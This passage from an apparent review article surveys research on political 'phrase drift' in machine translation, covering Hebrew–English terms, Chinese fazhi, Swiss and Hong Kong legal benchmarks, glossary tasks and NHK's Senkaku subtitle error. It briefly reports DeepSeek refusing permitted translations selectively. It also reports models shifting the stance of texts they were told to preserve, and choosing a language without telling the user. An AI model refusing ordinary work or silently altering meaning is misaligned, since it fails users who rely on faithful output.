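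The paper includes no model translations of speeches from different groups, which could settle some of this. Its one full example, the official versions of the sentence about press freedom, shows that the reference itself can differ from the source. The speaker said in German that there is freedom of the press in Europe. The official Swedish version is "I EU har vi tryckfrihet och pressfrihet", literally "In the EU we have freedom of printing and freedom of the press." The human translator narrowed Europe to the EU and added a traditional Swedish legal term. If a model wrote "I Europa har vi pressfrihet", which is closer to the German, its translation would share no three-word sequence with the reference.

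Lerner and Yvon have released all their models' translations, so other researchers could check directly whether neutral wording was replaced with familiar political phrases. The best starting point would be the 20 language pairs in which the models translated the speaker's own words, where the official translations can serve as the human baseline.

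## Experiments with contested political terms

A contested term is easier to test than a whole speech, because a researcher can find it in the source and check its translation. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) did this for Hebrew and English in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*. Their experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing phrase drift directly.

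### Hebrew and English

Levit and colleagues compared politically sensitive texts with translations between Hebrew and English by three chat models, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. They looked at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the territory that most English-language news organisations call the West Bank. ChatGPT-4's translations leaned left when it translated into English and right when it translated into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini kept closer to the source.

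Only some of these changes would count as phrase drift. Translating the Hebrew *mehabel* ("terrorist") as "militant" softens a loaded word. Translating "the West Bank" into Hebrew as *Yehuda ve-Shomron* ("Judea and Samaria") replaces a fairly neutral name with a loaded one, even though Hebrew has a literal equivalent of "West Bank". Levit and colleagues describe the leftward lean in English as moderation, which suggests that much of it was softening. Phrase drift is more likely in the translations into Hebrew.

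"Militant" is harder to classify. Many foreign editors prefer it because it avoids a verdict, while many Israeli readers would call it a euphemism. Whether a researcher counts *mehabel* (Hebrew for "terrorist") as drift or "militant" as softening depends on which word they treat as neutral. Reporting the word pairs along with the overall political lean lets readers apply their own standard.

### The target language or the developer

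The probability model predicts opposite leanings in English and Hebrew. "Militant" and "West Bank" are usual in English-language news, and *mehabel* and *Yehuda ve-Shomron* are usual in much of the Hebrew press. A translation system that tends to choose the usual phrase in each language would lean left in English and right in Hebrew without favouring either side overall.

The rival explanation is moderation by the developer. Companies train and instruct their assistants to avoid inflammatory language, and "militant" is less inflammatory than "terrorist". The two explanations, and a mixture of them, lead to different expectations:

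| Explanation | Into English | Into Hebrew | Differences between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual phrases in the target language | leans left | leans right | small |
| Moderation in every language | milder | milder | possibly large |
| Moderation mainly in English | milder | follows Hebrew usage | possibly large |
| **Result for the three models** | **ChatGPT-4 leaned left** | **ChatGPT-4 leaned right** | **clear** |

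Moderation in every language explains the results poorly, because it should have made the Hebrew milder too. Target-language usage explains ChatGPT-4's results well, but it explains those of the other two models less well, even though they were presumably trained on much the same public text. The mixed explanation fits all the results, but it is also the most flexible of the three and so the hardest to refute.

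The translation systems may also have differed in how well they handled Hebrew, which has far less training text than English. Levit and colleagues single this out as a difficulty. In the probability model, a system that understands the source less well relies more on the prior, so a system weaker in Hebrew could drift more under the same moderation policy.

One way to tell whether a model's wording comes from English usage or from moderation is to look for contested words that moderation would not add. For example, English-language reports often say "the occupied West Bank". If a model adds "occupied" where the Hebrew has only the plain name, English usage is the better explanation, since a cautious translator would leave the word out.

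Translations may also become milder without any company policy. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared the politeness of translated text with that of text by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The translations clustered around the middle of the politeness scale. The English originals may have been less extreme than the native texts, and the study measured politeness, not political loading. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a company's rules explain every use of "militant" in a translation.

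### More evidence on the two explanations

Research on other languages finds that both the language and the model's developer affect the output. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collected 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. DeepSeek's answers contained substantially more Chinese propaganda than OpenAI's. The propaganda was most common when the question was in the simplified characters of mainland China, less common in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and almost absent in English. Public training text alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between developers, and it is hard to see how a single policy would produce different results for the two scripts within one model. However, the study tested answers to questions, which allow a model more freedom than translation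 does.

*Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI* (Sharkey, 2025) distinguishes "mass ideology", which comes from the human texts in the training data, from "elite ideology", which comes from the restrictions developers add afterwards. To look for mass ideology, Sharkey put closely matched German sentences about the left and the right through DeepL, a specialised translation service. In the translations, the public's freedom "takes precedence over" individual freedom for the left, while individual freedom "is prioritised over" social equality for the right. Sharkey argues that the first wording makes the left's priorities seem natural and the second makes the right's seem imposed. The two phrases are weak evidence for this because they are near-synonyms, and neither is a stock political phrase.

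There is much stronger evidence that developers restrict what their models translate. In April 2025 DeepSeek produced a competent English version of a Taiwanese poem that ends by embracing democracy and freedom, then replaced it with a refusal within seconds. It translated an article blaming NATO expansion for the war in Ukraine but refused to translate a comparable article that was strongly pro-NATO. These refusals show that a developer can control which texts a model translates, but they do not show that the same controls change the wording of its translations.

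Restrictions also change quickly. Sharkey asked ChatGPT for translations slanted towards named ideologies, such as a feminist or a fascist version of a story. It refused 14 of 33 requests in 2023 and 2 of 41 in 2025. If moderation explains some of the Hebrew result, that part may already have changed, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with current models.

The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins to Encode Values* describes more drastic interference, in which models rewrite Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin, or add a sentence correcting the statement without marking it as an addition. It gives examples but does not measure how often this happens. A bilingual reader would easily spot these changes but could miss a single changed noun.

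### Russian and Chinese official texts

Official texts are useful because governments often publish their own translations. Ozyumenko and Larina (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Translation*, compared two English versions of Vladimir Putin's February 2024 interview with the American journalist Tucker Carlson. One is the version on the Kremlin's website, by a professional interpreter, and the other is DeepL's. These are some of their examples, with literal meanings added:

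| Russian source | Kremlin's English | DeepL's English |
|---|---|---|
| "Нами все время всех пугали" (they kept scaring everyone with us) | "They have been scaring everyone with us all along" | "We were always scaring everyone" |
| "открыли двери Украине в НАТО" (opened NATO's doors to Ukraine, with no subject) | "the doors of NATO were opened for Ukraine" | "we opened the door for Ukraine to NATO" |
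| "с барского плеча" (from the lord's shoulder, meaning as a lordly gift) | "generously bestowed" | "from the shoulder of the bard" |
| "госпереворот" (coup) | "coup" | "coup d'état" |
| "вынудили Гитлера" (forced Hitler) | "pushing Hitler" | "forced Hitler" |

Some of DeepL's mistakes are politically serious. When Putin complained that others used Russia to frighten people, DeepL translated this as Russia frightening people. But this is a grammatical error rather than a case of a familiar phrase replacing an exact one. Ozyumenko and Larina found that DeepL often translated figurative language word for word, which is almost the opposite of phrase drift.

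DeepL's "forced Hitler" is closer to the Russian than the Kremlin's official English translation, which uses the slightly milder "pushing". Putin was saying that Poland had forced Hitler to attack it and so begin the Second World War. An evaluator who treated the official translation as correct would penalise DeepL for keeping the stronger verb.

Chat assistants may translate less literally than DeepL, whose output here is from 2024. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) covered 54 languages and found that machine translations were still more literal than human ones, although recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. When the researchers told a model to revise its own translation repeatedly, each version was less literal than the one before. Asking an assistant to polish a decree may therefore give it more chances to replace "persons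 who entered the country without authorisation" with a familiar political phrase. This is a guess, because the study measured literalness in general rather than changes in political wording.

Chinese government reports present a different problem, because the source is already full of slogans. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (He and Ghassemiazghandi, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 passages of the government's 2023 work report. Three experienced translators rated the results out of 6, giving an average of 5.53 for fluency and coherence but only 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy. One of the main faults was that ChatGPT translated politically specific terms generically, which, if it has any political effect, softens the text. An earlier comparison, *The Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Translating China-specific Discourse Text*, similarly found that ChatGPT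 had some advantages over Google Translate, Youdao and DeepL on the Communist Party's 2022 congress report, but handled ideology and culturally loaded terms poorly.

The Chinese government's official English is sometimes milder than its Chinese. The report describes the party congress as 胜利召开, literally "victoriously convened", which the official translation renders as "successfully convened". The translation also renders 疫情要防住, roughly "the epidemic must be held back", as "responding effectively to Covid-19". If a model wrote "victoriously convened", it would sound like propaganda to an English reader, but it would be faithful to the source. Researchers who compared the model's output only with the official English could mistake the phrase for loaded wording that the model had added.

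### One statement in Russian and Ukrainian

Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, tested a more recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, in January 2026. The text was the English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In one conversation, entirely in Russian, Smirnov asked the model to translate the statement, explain its political meaning and describe its signatories. In a second conversation, Smirnov made the same requests in Ukrainian, using the same English text.

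The paper compares ChatGPT's political analyses of an English document, one written in Russian and the other in Ukrainian, rather than translations of it. The two analyses agreed on most of the facts but differed sharply in how they described the signatories. The Russian analysis called them a "quasi-elite" and accused them of "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" practising "normative restraint from below". *We're Cooked!* wrongly cites the paper as evidence that translating a document can legitimise or delegitimise its signatories, depending on whether the source is Russian or Ukrainian.

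Smirnov thinks training data is the most plausible cause, because Russian state media and allied outlets produce much of the Russian text about Ukrainian activists. That would be similar to what Waight and colleagues found for Chinese. But Smirnov ran each conversation only once and acknowledges that some of the difference could be random.

The paper's appendix contains the translations as well, so it is possible to compare them with the English. One phrase in the opening sentence is a candidate for phrase drift:

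| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Published English | "counteracting the Russian information war" |
| ChatGPT's Russian | "противодействовали российской информационной войне" (counteracted the Russian information war) |
| ChatGPT's Ukrainian | "протидіяли російській інформаційній агресії" (counteracted Russian information aggression) |

The English text comes from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Joint statement by civil society representatives on the first political steps*. The Ukrainian wording passes the tests of availability and loading, because Ukrainian has an ordinary equivalent of "information war" and "aggression" assigns blame more firmly than "war". It would take a corpus count to establish whether "information aggression" is the more common phrase in Ukrainian. The source is hardly neutral, and a single run cannot show whether the substitution recurs. ChatGPT also had a web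 address to work from, so it may simply have taken the phrase from the Ukrainian version of the statement that the Center published.

Elsewhere, the translations don't follow the politics of the analyses. Where the Russian version refers to sanctions against "the aggressor state", the Ukrainian one has only "RF", for Russian Federation. The Russian version warns against separate talks with Russia "and its occupation structures", while the Ukrainian one omits those structures. Both translations condense the original, which may explain these differences. But if Russian state media had shifted the model's Russian wording towards Moscow's position, the Russian version should not have the harsher terms for Russia. In the same conversation, the model then wrote an analysis that resembled Russian state commentary. This is only one document, but it suggests that a source text can constrain a model's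 wording even when the model's own commentary leans heavily the other way.

### A recipe for the enemy

In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov asked eight models to translate English recipes into the language of the user's "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the requests in 17 languages. Some recipes were for a national dish, such as one associated with speakers of the request's language, and others were for plain pancakes. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large and four Chinese models.

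A careful translator would ask which language the user meant. Claude and GPT-5 asked more often than the other models, but models often chose a language without asking. All eight chose Russian for some requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, Arabic for some in Hebrew, and Lao for some in Thai. Russian was the most frequent choice other than English for almost every combination of model and label. Claude produced 11 pairings of request language and output language, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM-5 produced 41 and 42.

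Russian also dominated under "neighbour", the label the researchers included as a neutral comparison, and several of the request languages belong to countries that border Russia. Russian had a higher share for pancakes than for national dishes, so the models seem to have defaulted to it when they had less information. The results may therefore not reflect the models' views about who is an aggressor, and the researchers warn against treating the choice of a language as a political endorsement.

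The study's 15,680 responses cover only 1,568 different combinations of model and request. Each model answered each of 196 requests ten times at a temperature of zero, so the repeats add little evidence. The study is exploratory and reports no inferential statistics. GPT-4o classified the responses.

The experiment's main limitation for studying phrase drift is that it measured which language the model chose, not how it worded the translation. A model could choose Russian and then translate the pancake recipe perfectly. The experiment does show that models may fill a gap in a request with a common association without telling the user. Phrase drift would be a smaller version of this, in which a decree leaves open whether the people it describes are "illegal" and the translation supplies an answer.

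### Loaded words in the request

The user's wording can also affect the output. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched pairs of questions about American, British and Australian politics. The questions in a pair differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" versus "illegal immigrants". The researchers had a language model suggest the pairs, then checked them. The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text.

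Changing the terms moved a model's position by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses the new terms. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Adding a political assumption to the question, such as pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth, had a larger average effect of 1.14 points.

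Some of the change in answers may be reasonable. As Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out, contested labels can carry different assumptions, so the two questions in a pair may not mean quite the same thing. A person might also answer them differently. But the effect appeared in all the models, so they probably don't treat the two terms as synonyms.

The study was entirely in English and did not involve translation, but it suggests an easy experiment. One user would ask for a translation of "this decree about illegal immigrants" and another for a translation of "this decree about undocumented migrants". If the wording of the two translations differed, part of the drift would come from the request. The study also suggests how drift could spread. If an assistant translates the decree with "illegal immigrants" and then answers questions about it, the loaded term is already in its context and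 might shift its answers in the same direction.

### Rewriting without translation

If models also change political meaning when they rewrite a text in the same language, some apparent translation problems are not caused by translation. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this at Oxford and at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They had nine models improve social media posts, or write new ones from people's arguments, on 13 contested topics, and instructed the models to preserve the original voice and meaning.

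The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers per topic, and subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's. For the main analysis they used balanced samples of posts for and against, and dropped any rewrite that switched sides, so the analysis measured only changes in strength. One of Google's models, Gemma 3 12B, made posts more favourable to every topic in the main dataset except atheism, and results for the other models were broadly similar. A summary of the work, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models tended to favour, and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

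So political meaning probably can shift without a change of language, though the scores leave some doubt about how much. The classifiers measure how closely a text resembles typical posts for or against a topic. If posts against feminism are ruder than posts in favour of it, polishing the grammar and removing the insults could raise the score without changing the opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores moved as expected when they told a model to adopt, for example, a conservative viewpoint. This shows that the scores respond to opinion, but they may also respond to tone.

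The models' stated views only roughly predicted these shifts, with a correlation of 0.41 between a model's directly stated view on a topic and the bias in its rewrites. On atheism, the stated views were favourable but the rewrites were unfavourable. Testing a translation model with direct questions about politics could therefore miss how it changes the views expressed in the texts it translates.

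In a separate test, the researchers recreated a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains a post. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. By removing X's instructions one at a time, the researchers traced the imbalance to a single line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Unlike translation, the task was to add context rather than preserve meaning, but the result shows that a developer's instruction can produce a political lean. Translation services built on chat models also run on such instructions, and a researcher with access to those instructions could test them in the same way.

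*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models preserve a stance, whether it is neutral or takes a side. A model wrote a short argument from one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and a second copy of the model read the argument and identified its stance. The researchers did this 100 times for each stance on 112 debate topics. With the standard prompts, none of the nine models identified the original stance more than 70% of the time, averaged over all five stances.

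When one copy of GPT-5.4 wrote a neutral argument, a second copy classified it as neutral about 70% of the time. The rate for other models ranged from 31% to 92%. GPT-5.4 recovered moderate positions much less often, 15% of the time for "agree" and 14% for "disagree", mostly because the second copy classified moderate arguments as strong ones.

These figures probably overstate the risk for translation, because the model wrote from only a label and a topic, whereas a translator has a full text to follow. Arguing for even a moderate position also tends to make a writer sound convinced of it. The second copy may also have misread arguments that were suitably moderate, and a small comparison with human readers suggested that errors arose in both the writing and the reading. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work against the intended stance, with more reasoning, raised its overall rate from 59% to 78%.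 It could be worth trying a similar check on translations, in which the model compares each loaded phrase in its draft with the source.

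## Statutes, legal terms and glossaries

A translator has less freedom with a statute than with a speech, because courts and officials act on the statute's exact words. Many legal terms have a fixed effect, and a near-synonym may have a different one. *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating "accused" as "convict", which turns a person facing a charge into one found guilty.

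A translation of a statute also has to repeat terms exactly, because a lawyer who finds two phrases in one statute may conclude that they mean different things. Suppose the Spanish decree uses "personas que ingresaron al país sin autorización" in both Article 4 and Article 9. If the English has "persons who entered the country without authorisation" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other, readers could reasonably think that the articles cover different groups.

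Familiar English legal phrases often name something specific to the law of English-speaking countries, so using one in a translation implies that the foreign law has the same thing. The use of "rule of law" in translations from Chinese is a well-documented example.

### Three ways to translate *fazhi*

A 1999 amendment added two related expressions to China's constitution. *Yifa zhiguo* (依法治国) literally means governing the country according to law. *Fazhi* (法治) combines the characters for "law" and "govern", and can also be short for *yifa zhiguo*. The official English translation uses "law-based governance" for *yifa zhiguo* and "rule of law" for *fazhi*.

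The official choice is defensible. According to the University of Cologne's *rule by law*, the two characters of *fazhi* together mean "law governs", which is an essential part of the rule of law. An English-language book in a Chinese series on "core socialist values", *法治(英文版)(社会主义核心价值观·关键词)*, contrasts *fazhi* with "rule of man" and says everyone should obey the law, "including the governors". Freie Universität Berlin's *Fazhi in China* describes a longer disagreement within China. The Party and some legal theorists have valued *fazhi* mainly for efficiency, security and predictability, but the discussion has included the protection of rights from the start.

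Critics of translating *fazhi* as "rule of law" point to what the phrase means outside China. In Decoding China's *Rule of Law* (2025), Oud quotes the United Nations definition, under which the state itself is accountable to laws that are "equally enforced and independently adjudicated". In China the Party leads and supervises the legal system, so Oud suggests "rule of law" may be the wrong translation. China Policy's *'rule of law' 法治 fǎzhì* goes further, calling it misleading and recommending "rule by law" or "law-based governance" instead. Peking University's *Rule of law* (2022) also concludes that *fazhi* and "rule of law" differ in meaning, partly because Chinese tradition did not treat law as divine or natural.

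"Rule by law" creates the opposite problem. In English it usually describes a government that uses law as a tool without being bound by it. This may accurately describe the Party's practice, but it is not what an official who praises *fazhi* means, and even less what a Chinese lawyer means when demanding *fazhi* as a limit on official power. The word "rule" can also cause problems in translations of *yifa zhiguo*. HKU's *govern the country according to law 依法治國* reproduces 2012 advice from He Haibo, who preferred "govern the country according to law" because "rule the country" suggests domination from above.

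"Law-based governance" is milder than either, but it loses the suggestion that law stands above the people who govern. Using it for both expressions in the constitution would also blur the distinction between them, because China would then promise to practise law-based governance and to build a state with law-based governance.

| English for *fazhi* | What it suggests | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
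| rule of law | law binds the government | readers who think the Party stands above the law |
| rule by law | the government uses law as a tool | Chinese officials, and lawyers who want law to bind them |
| law-based governance | the government follows legal procedures | readers on either side who think it avoids the dispute |

None of the three is neutral to every reader, and the best choice depends partly on who is speaking and why someone needs the translation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, keeps "rule of law" in *Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law Is a New Development*, its translation of an article about Xi's legal doctrine. Readers can view the Chinese beside the English, so those who know both languages can check the choice.

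This makes *fazhi* a difficult term for testing phrase drift. "Rule of law" is the official English and almost certainly the most common of the three phrases, so if a model writes it, researchers cannot tell from the output alone whether the model has learned an accepted translation or defaulted to the familiar phrase. Either way, they would count it as correct if they used the official English as their reference and as an error if they followed China Policy's advice.

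### Swiss laws and court rulings

No published study appears to have counted how often neutral wording in statutes becomes politically loaded in translation. Most tests of legal translation measure general accuracy. Switzerland provides good material for these tests because it publishes federal laws in German, French and Italian, and some also in Romansh and English.

Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) collected more than 180,000 matched passages for *SwiLTra-Bench* from Swiss laws, press releases and headnotes (summaries of landmark court rulings). They put each law entirely in either the training data or the test data, so no law they used to train a model appeared in the test.

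Members of the research team with Swiss law degrees then scored translations by four models from 0 to 100. They had the source text and the official translation in front of them, and judged mainly accuracy and completeness, giving less weight to style. These were the average scores:

| Model | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with extra training on Swiss legal texts | 85.7 | 84.9 |
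| MADLAD-400-7B, a specialised translation model | 83.8 | 71.8 |

All four models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method. An expert with the source text could have noticed a loaded phrase, but the score doesn't show why a translation lost points. An expert who saw the phrase as a matter of style would have deducted few points. The experts also often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

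Automatic scores were a limited substitute for expert scores. Niklaus and colleagues built a judge from two language models, and its scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.48 for a recent version of COMET and below 0.2 for METEOR, an older measure based on matching words.

Niklaus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on Swiss legal texts. The larger models did better on metrics that use a language model or neural network, but the results of these metrics tended to conflict with those of BLEU and a similar measure of overlapping characters. The researchers suggest that conveying the meaning may matter more than using certain exact terms. But the larger models may also have replaced some official terms with paraphrases, which could be a serious fault in a statute.

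The English versions of Swiss laws are not legally binding, and the lawyers on the team found them occasionally less precise. Every model scored worse when translating from English than from German, French or Italian. A researcher who used the English text as the standard for detecting phrase drift could mistake an earlier translator's choice of words for the wording of the law itself.

### Hong Kong, the European Union and Canada

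In Hong Kong, the English and Chinese versions of a statute have equal legal authority, but most court proceedings are still in English. In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2025) tested whether language models could translate judgments into Chinese. They collected 344 bilingual judgments from the territory's highest court and compared 13 models.

Each model translated the judgments both alone and as a team of seven "agents", copies of the model with different jobs. One agent looked up terms in the Hong Kong government's legal glossaries, another translated, and others checked meaning, terms, citations and style. With GPT-4o, the team scored 85.1 on a version of COMET, compared with 69.4 for the model alone.

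Xuan and Kit then removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed. For the three models in this test, removing the glossary lowered the score by 4.6 to 4.8 points, while removing the agent that polished style lowered it by less than 1. But the score depends partly on similarity to the official translation, which probably uses much of the same vocabulary as the glossary. The glossary therefore brought the translations closer to official usage, but didn't necessarily make their wording more neutral.

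In a separate test, ten certified legal translators rated 200 passages from one criminal appeal. They gave the GPT-4o team higher marks for accuracy than the official human translation, but lower marks for coherence and style. Like the Swiss test, this one had no separate category for loaded words, though a translator who considered one inaccurate could have lowered the passage's accuracy mark.

Familiarity with the test texts is a particular problem for European Union law. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) uses 77 EU documents on data protection to compare GPT-4o with eTranslation, the European Commission's translation service. Because eTranslation may have an advantage on EU legal texts, the study also compares them on a general collection of translated sentences. This check concerns overall quality, but a test of phrase drift would need a similar check.

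Canada has plenty of material for such a test. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) describes a public collection of more than 5,000 Canadian laws and regulations and 116,000 court and tribunal rulings. Most of the texts exist in both English and French. The collection contains no evaluation of translation systems.

### From "accused" to "troublemaker"

Singh and colleagues come closest to counting loaded replacements in legal translation. They studied court judgments translated from English into Mizo, a language of northeast India with about 830,000 speakers. They trained a version of NLLB-200, a specialised translation model, on professional translations of judgments, then examined its output for 230 test passages chosen for their legal terms.

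In five of these passages (2.2%), the model chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning. For example, it translated "accused" as *pawikhawihtu*, or "troublemaker". This resembles phrase drift, because "accused" means that someone faces a charge, while *pawikhawihtu* suggests bad conduct. A more suitable Mizo word was probably available, since the professional translators also normally used a Mizo word for "accused".

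It is unclear whether *pawikhawihtu* is also the more common word in Mizo. Much of the Mizo text available for training is religious, which might make words for wrongdoers more common than words for defendants, but Singh and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They also did not list all five substitutions, so the other four may not involve loaded wording. With so few cases, the overall rate of meaning changes could plausibly be between about 1% and 5%.

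The model's most common fault was keeping an English term where the human translator had used a Mizo one. It did this in 50 passages and the reverse in 19. Keeping a foreign term can make a text harder to read, but it avoids choosing a loaded equivalent. The professional translators did this deliberately with the names of institutions, almost always keeping "court" and "magistrate" in English. A translator of Chinese could also keep *fazhi* and explain it in a note.

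In some errors, the model substituted standard wording that had no political meaning. It changed "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is the law's usual title but not the one the court used. It also changed "District Councils" to "District Council", which can alter which body the judgment refers to. Such errors were rare, as the model copied 814 of 842 names correctly.

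Improving a model's general quality may not fix its legal terms. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) tested translation of Brazil's constitution into Nheengatu, an Amazonian language. In one comparison, a model about twice as large scored higher on general quality but used the correct terms no more often. Longer training also raised the general score but made the legal terms worse. Many of the remaining errors involved conventional legal terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate".

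### Making a model follow a glossary

A glossary lists the translation a model should use for each term. Early systems forced these translations into the output while searching for the best wording, which slowed the systems down and made their output less fluent. Later, developers marked the required terms in training examples or rewarded the model for using them. With a chat model, they can also include the glossary in the prompt.

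The annual WMT competition measures how well this works. In its terminology task (WMT, 2026), each system translates the same texts with no glossary, with a glossary of specialist terms, and with a glossary of words picked at random from the text. The random glossary helps show whether the specialist terms are particularly useful or whether any translated words would help as much.

The 2025 task included translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) reports that the two top-ranked systems used the required terms 99.1% and 98.2% of the time. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), small general-purpose models with about 4 billion parameters used the required translation for only roughly 40% to 55% of the specialist terms, but for 77% to 96% of the random words.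 Most of the random words were ordinary ones, which the models would probably have translated as required anyway.

A glossary is useful against phrase drift only when it overrides what the model would have written. Liao and Melero had their model translate medical texts without a glossary, and classed an example as "hard" if the model missed at least one required term. They then trained several copies of the model on the same number of glossary examples but varied the share of hard ones. The copy trained only on hard examples used 89.9% of the required terms in the 2025 test, compared with 78.7% for the copy trained on none.

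Training on hard examples did not seem to harm the rest of the translation. The score for overlap with human translations was 66.5 for the copy trained without hard examples and between 67.0 and 67.4 for the copies trained with some. So a model can learn to use a listed term instead of its usual wording without translating worse overall, at least in technical texts. If a model tends to write "illegal immigrants", a decree that requires the wording "persons who entered the country without authorisation" would be a suitable hard example for training it.

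The 2026 competition used longer documents and larger glossaries, and many glossary entries did not apply to the document being translated. The best average among the leading systems was 95.7%, close to the 96.4% for the human reference translation. In English–Polish, five of the listed systems used the required terms more often than the human translator. The main track covered engineering, technology and medicine, but not law. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), however, reports that models were still well behind human experts in following expert terminology in English and Turkish scientific texts.

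Even 95.7% could be too low for a statute, because one stray synonym can be enough to start an argument about what a law means. If a term occurs 40 times and each occurrence independently has a 95.7% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.957^40, or about 17%. In practice, errors may cluster in a few documents, so more documents would have none.

Attempts to improve fluency can replace a required term with a different phrase. In one of Liao and Melero's examples, an English text mentions "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", British and American names for the same part of a car. The glossary gives one Polish term for both, so a translation that follows it has to repeat the term. When the researchers had the model polish its translations, it replaced one of the two uses with a different Polish phrase. The edited version scored 0.13 higher on CometKiwi, a metric that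 doesn't need a reference translation. The researchers then accepted an edit only if it raised the CometKiwi score without reducing the use of required terms. Legal translation needs a similar safeguard, because an editing step that removes repetition could replace a neutral term with "illegal immigrants" for variety.

### What a glossary leaves out

The decree's neutral Spanish wording is an ordinary description, not a legal term, so an official glossary may well omit it. Even if the whole phrase were added, a glossary couldn't list every other way a decree might describe the same people, such as "quienes entraron sin permiso" ("those who entered without permission"). Liao and Melero also note that software may fail to recognise a listed term in an inflected form, in which case the model never receives the entry.

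A list of forbidden phrases could cover more cases, since there are fewer common slogans than neutral descriptions. But it would have to take the source text into account. Banning "illegal immigrants" everywhere would keep the phrase out of the translated decree and would also soften the translation of a politician's speech that says "inmigrantes ilegales".

Glossaries also work poorly for terms whose meaning depends on the speaker. A single entry for *fazhi* would have to cover how both a Party official and a lawyer who wants to limit the Party's power use the term. A model could follow that entry exactly and still misrepresent one of them.

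An official glossary promotes consistency, but it also enforces any political choices its compilers made. If a ministry's glossary translates the decree's neutral phrase as "illegal immigrants", a model that always follows it will score 100% for terminology and produce the loaded phrase every time.

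## Failures reported in public translation services

Failures in public translation services come to light when somebody notices a bad translation and complains, unlike in experiments, where researchers choose the texts. Reports of these failures show that contested wording reaches real audiences, and sometimes show the consequences for the organisation responsible. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because nobody counts the faulty translations that readers accepted. A translation that uses a foreign name for a disputed island will also attract far more complaints than one that uses "illegal immigrants" in a decree.

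### Disputed islands in NHK's subtitles

On 10 February 2025, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK reported in English on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. NHK streamed its English broadcasts online with subtitles in several languages. According to Jiji Press's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), the subtitle system created English text from the audio, and Google's AI translation converted it into the other languages in real time.

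Some of NHK's Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands by their Chinese name, Diaoyu. An NHK employee noticed the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands" (The Japan News, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report*, 2025). NHK ended the whole multilingual service that day and announced the decision on Wednesday. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said the translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

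The Japan News puts the number of subtitle languages at nine and Jiji Press at ten, but neither lists them all. One of them may have counted simplified and traditional Chinese separately, but this is a guess. On either count, viewers lost subtitles in at least eight other languages after an error in the Chinese ones.

A scandal six months earlier may explain why NHK reacted so strongly to the Chinese name for the islands. In August 2024, a Chinese newscaster said on NHK's Chinese-language news that the islands were Chinese territory. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Inaba apologised at a meeting of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and that the newscaster lost his contract.

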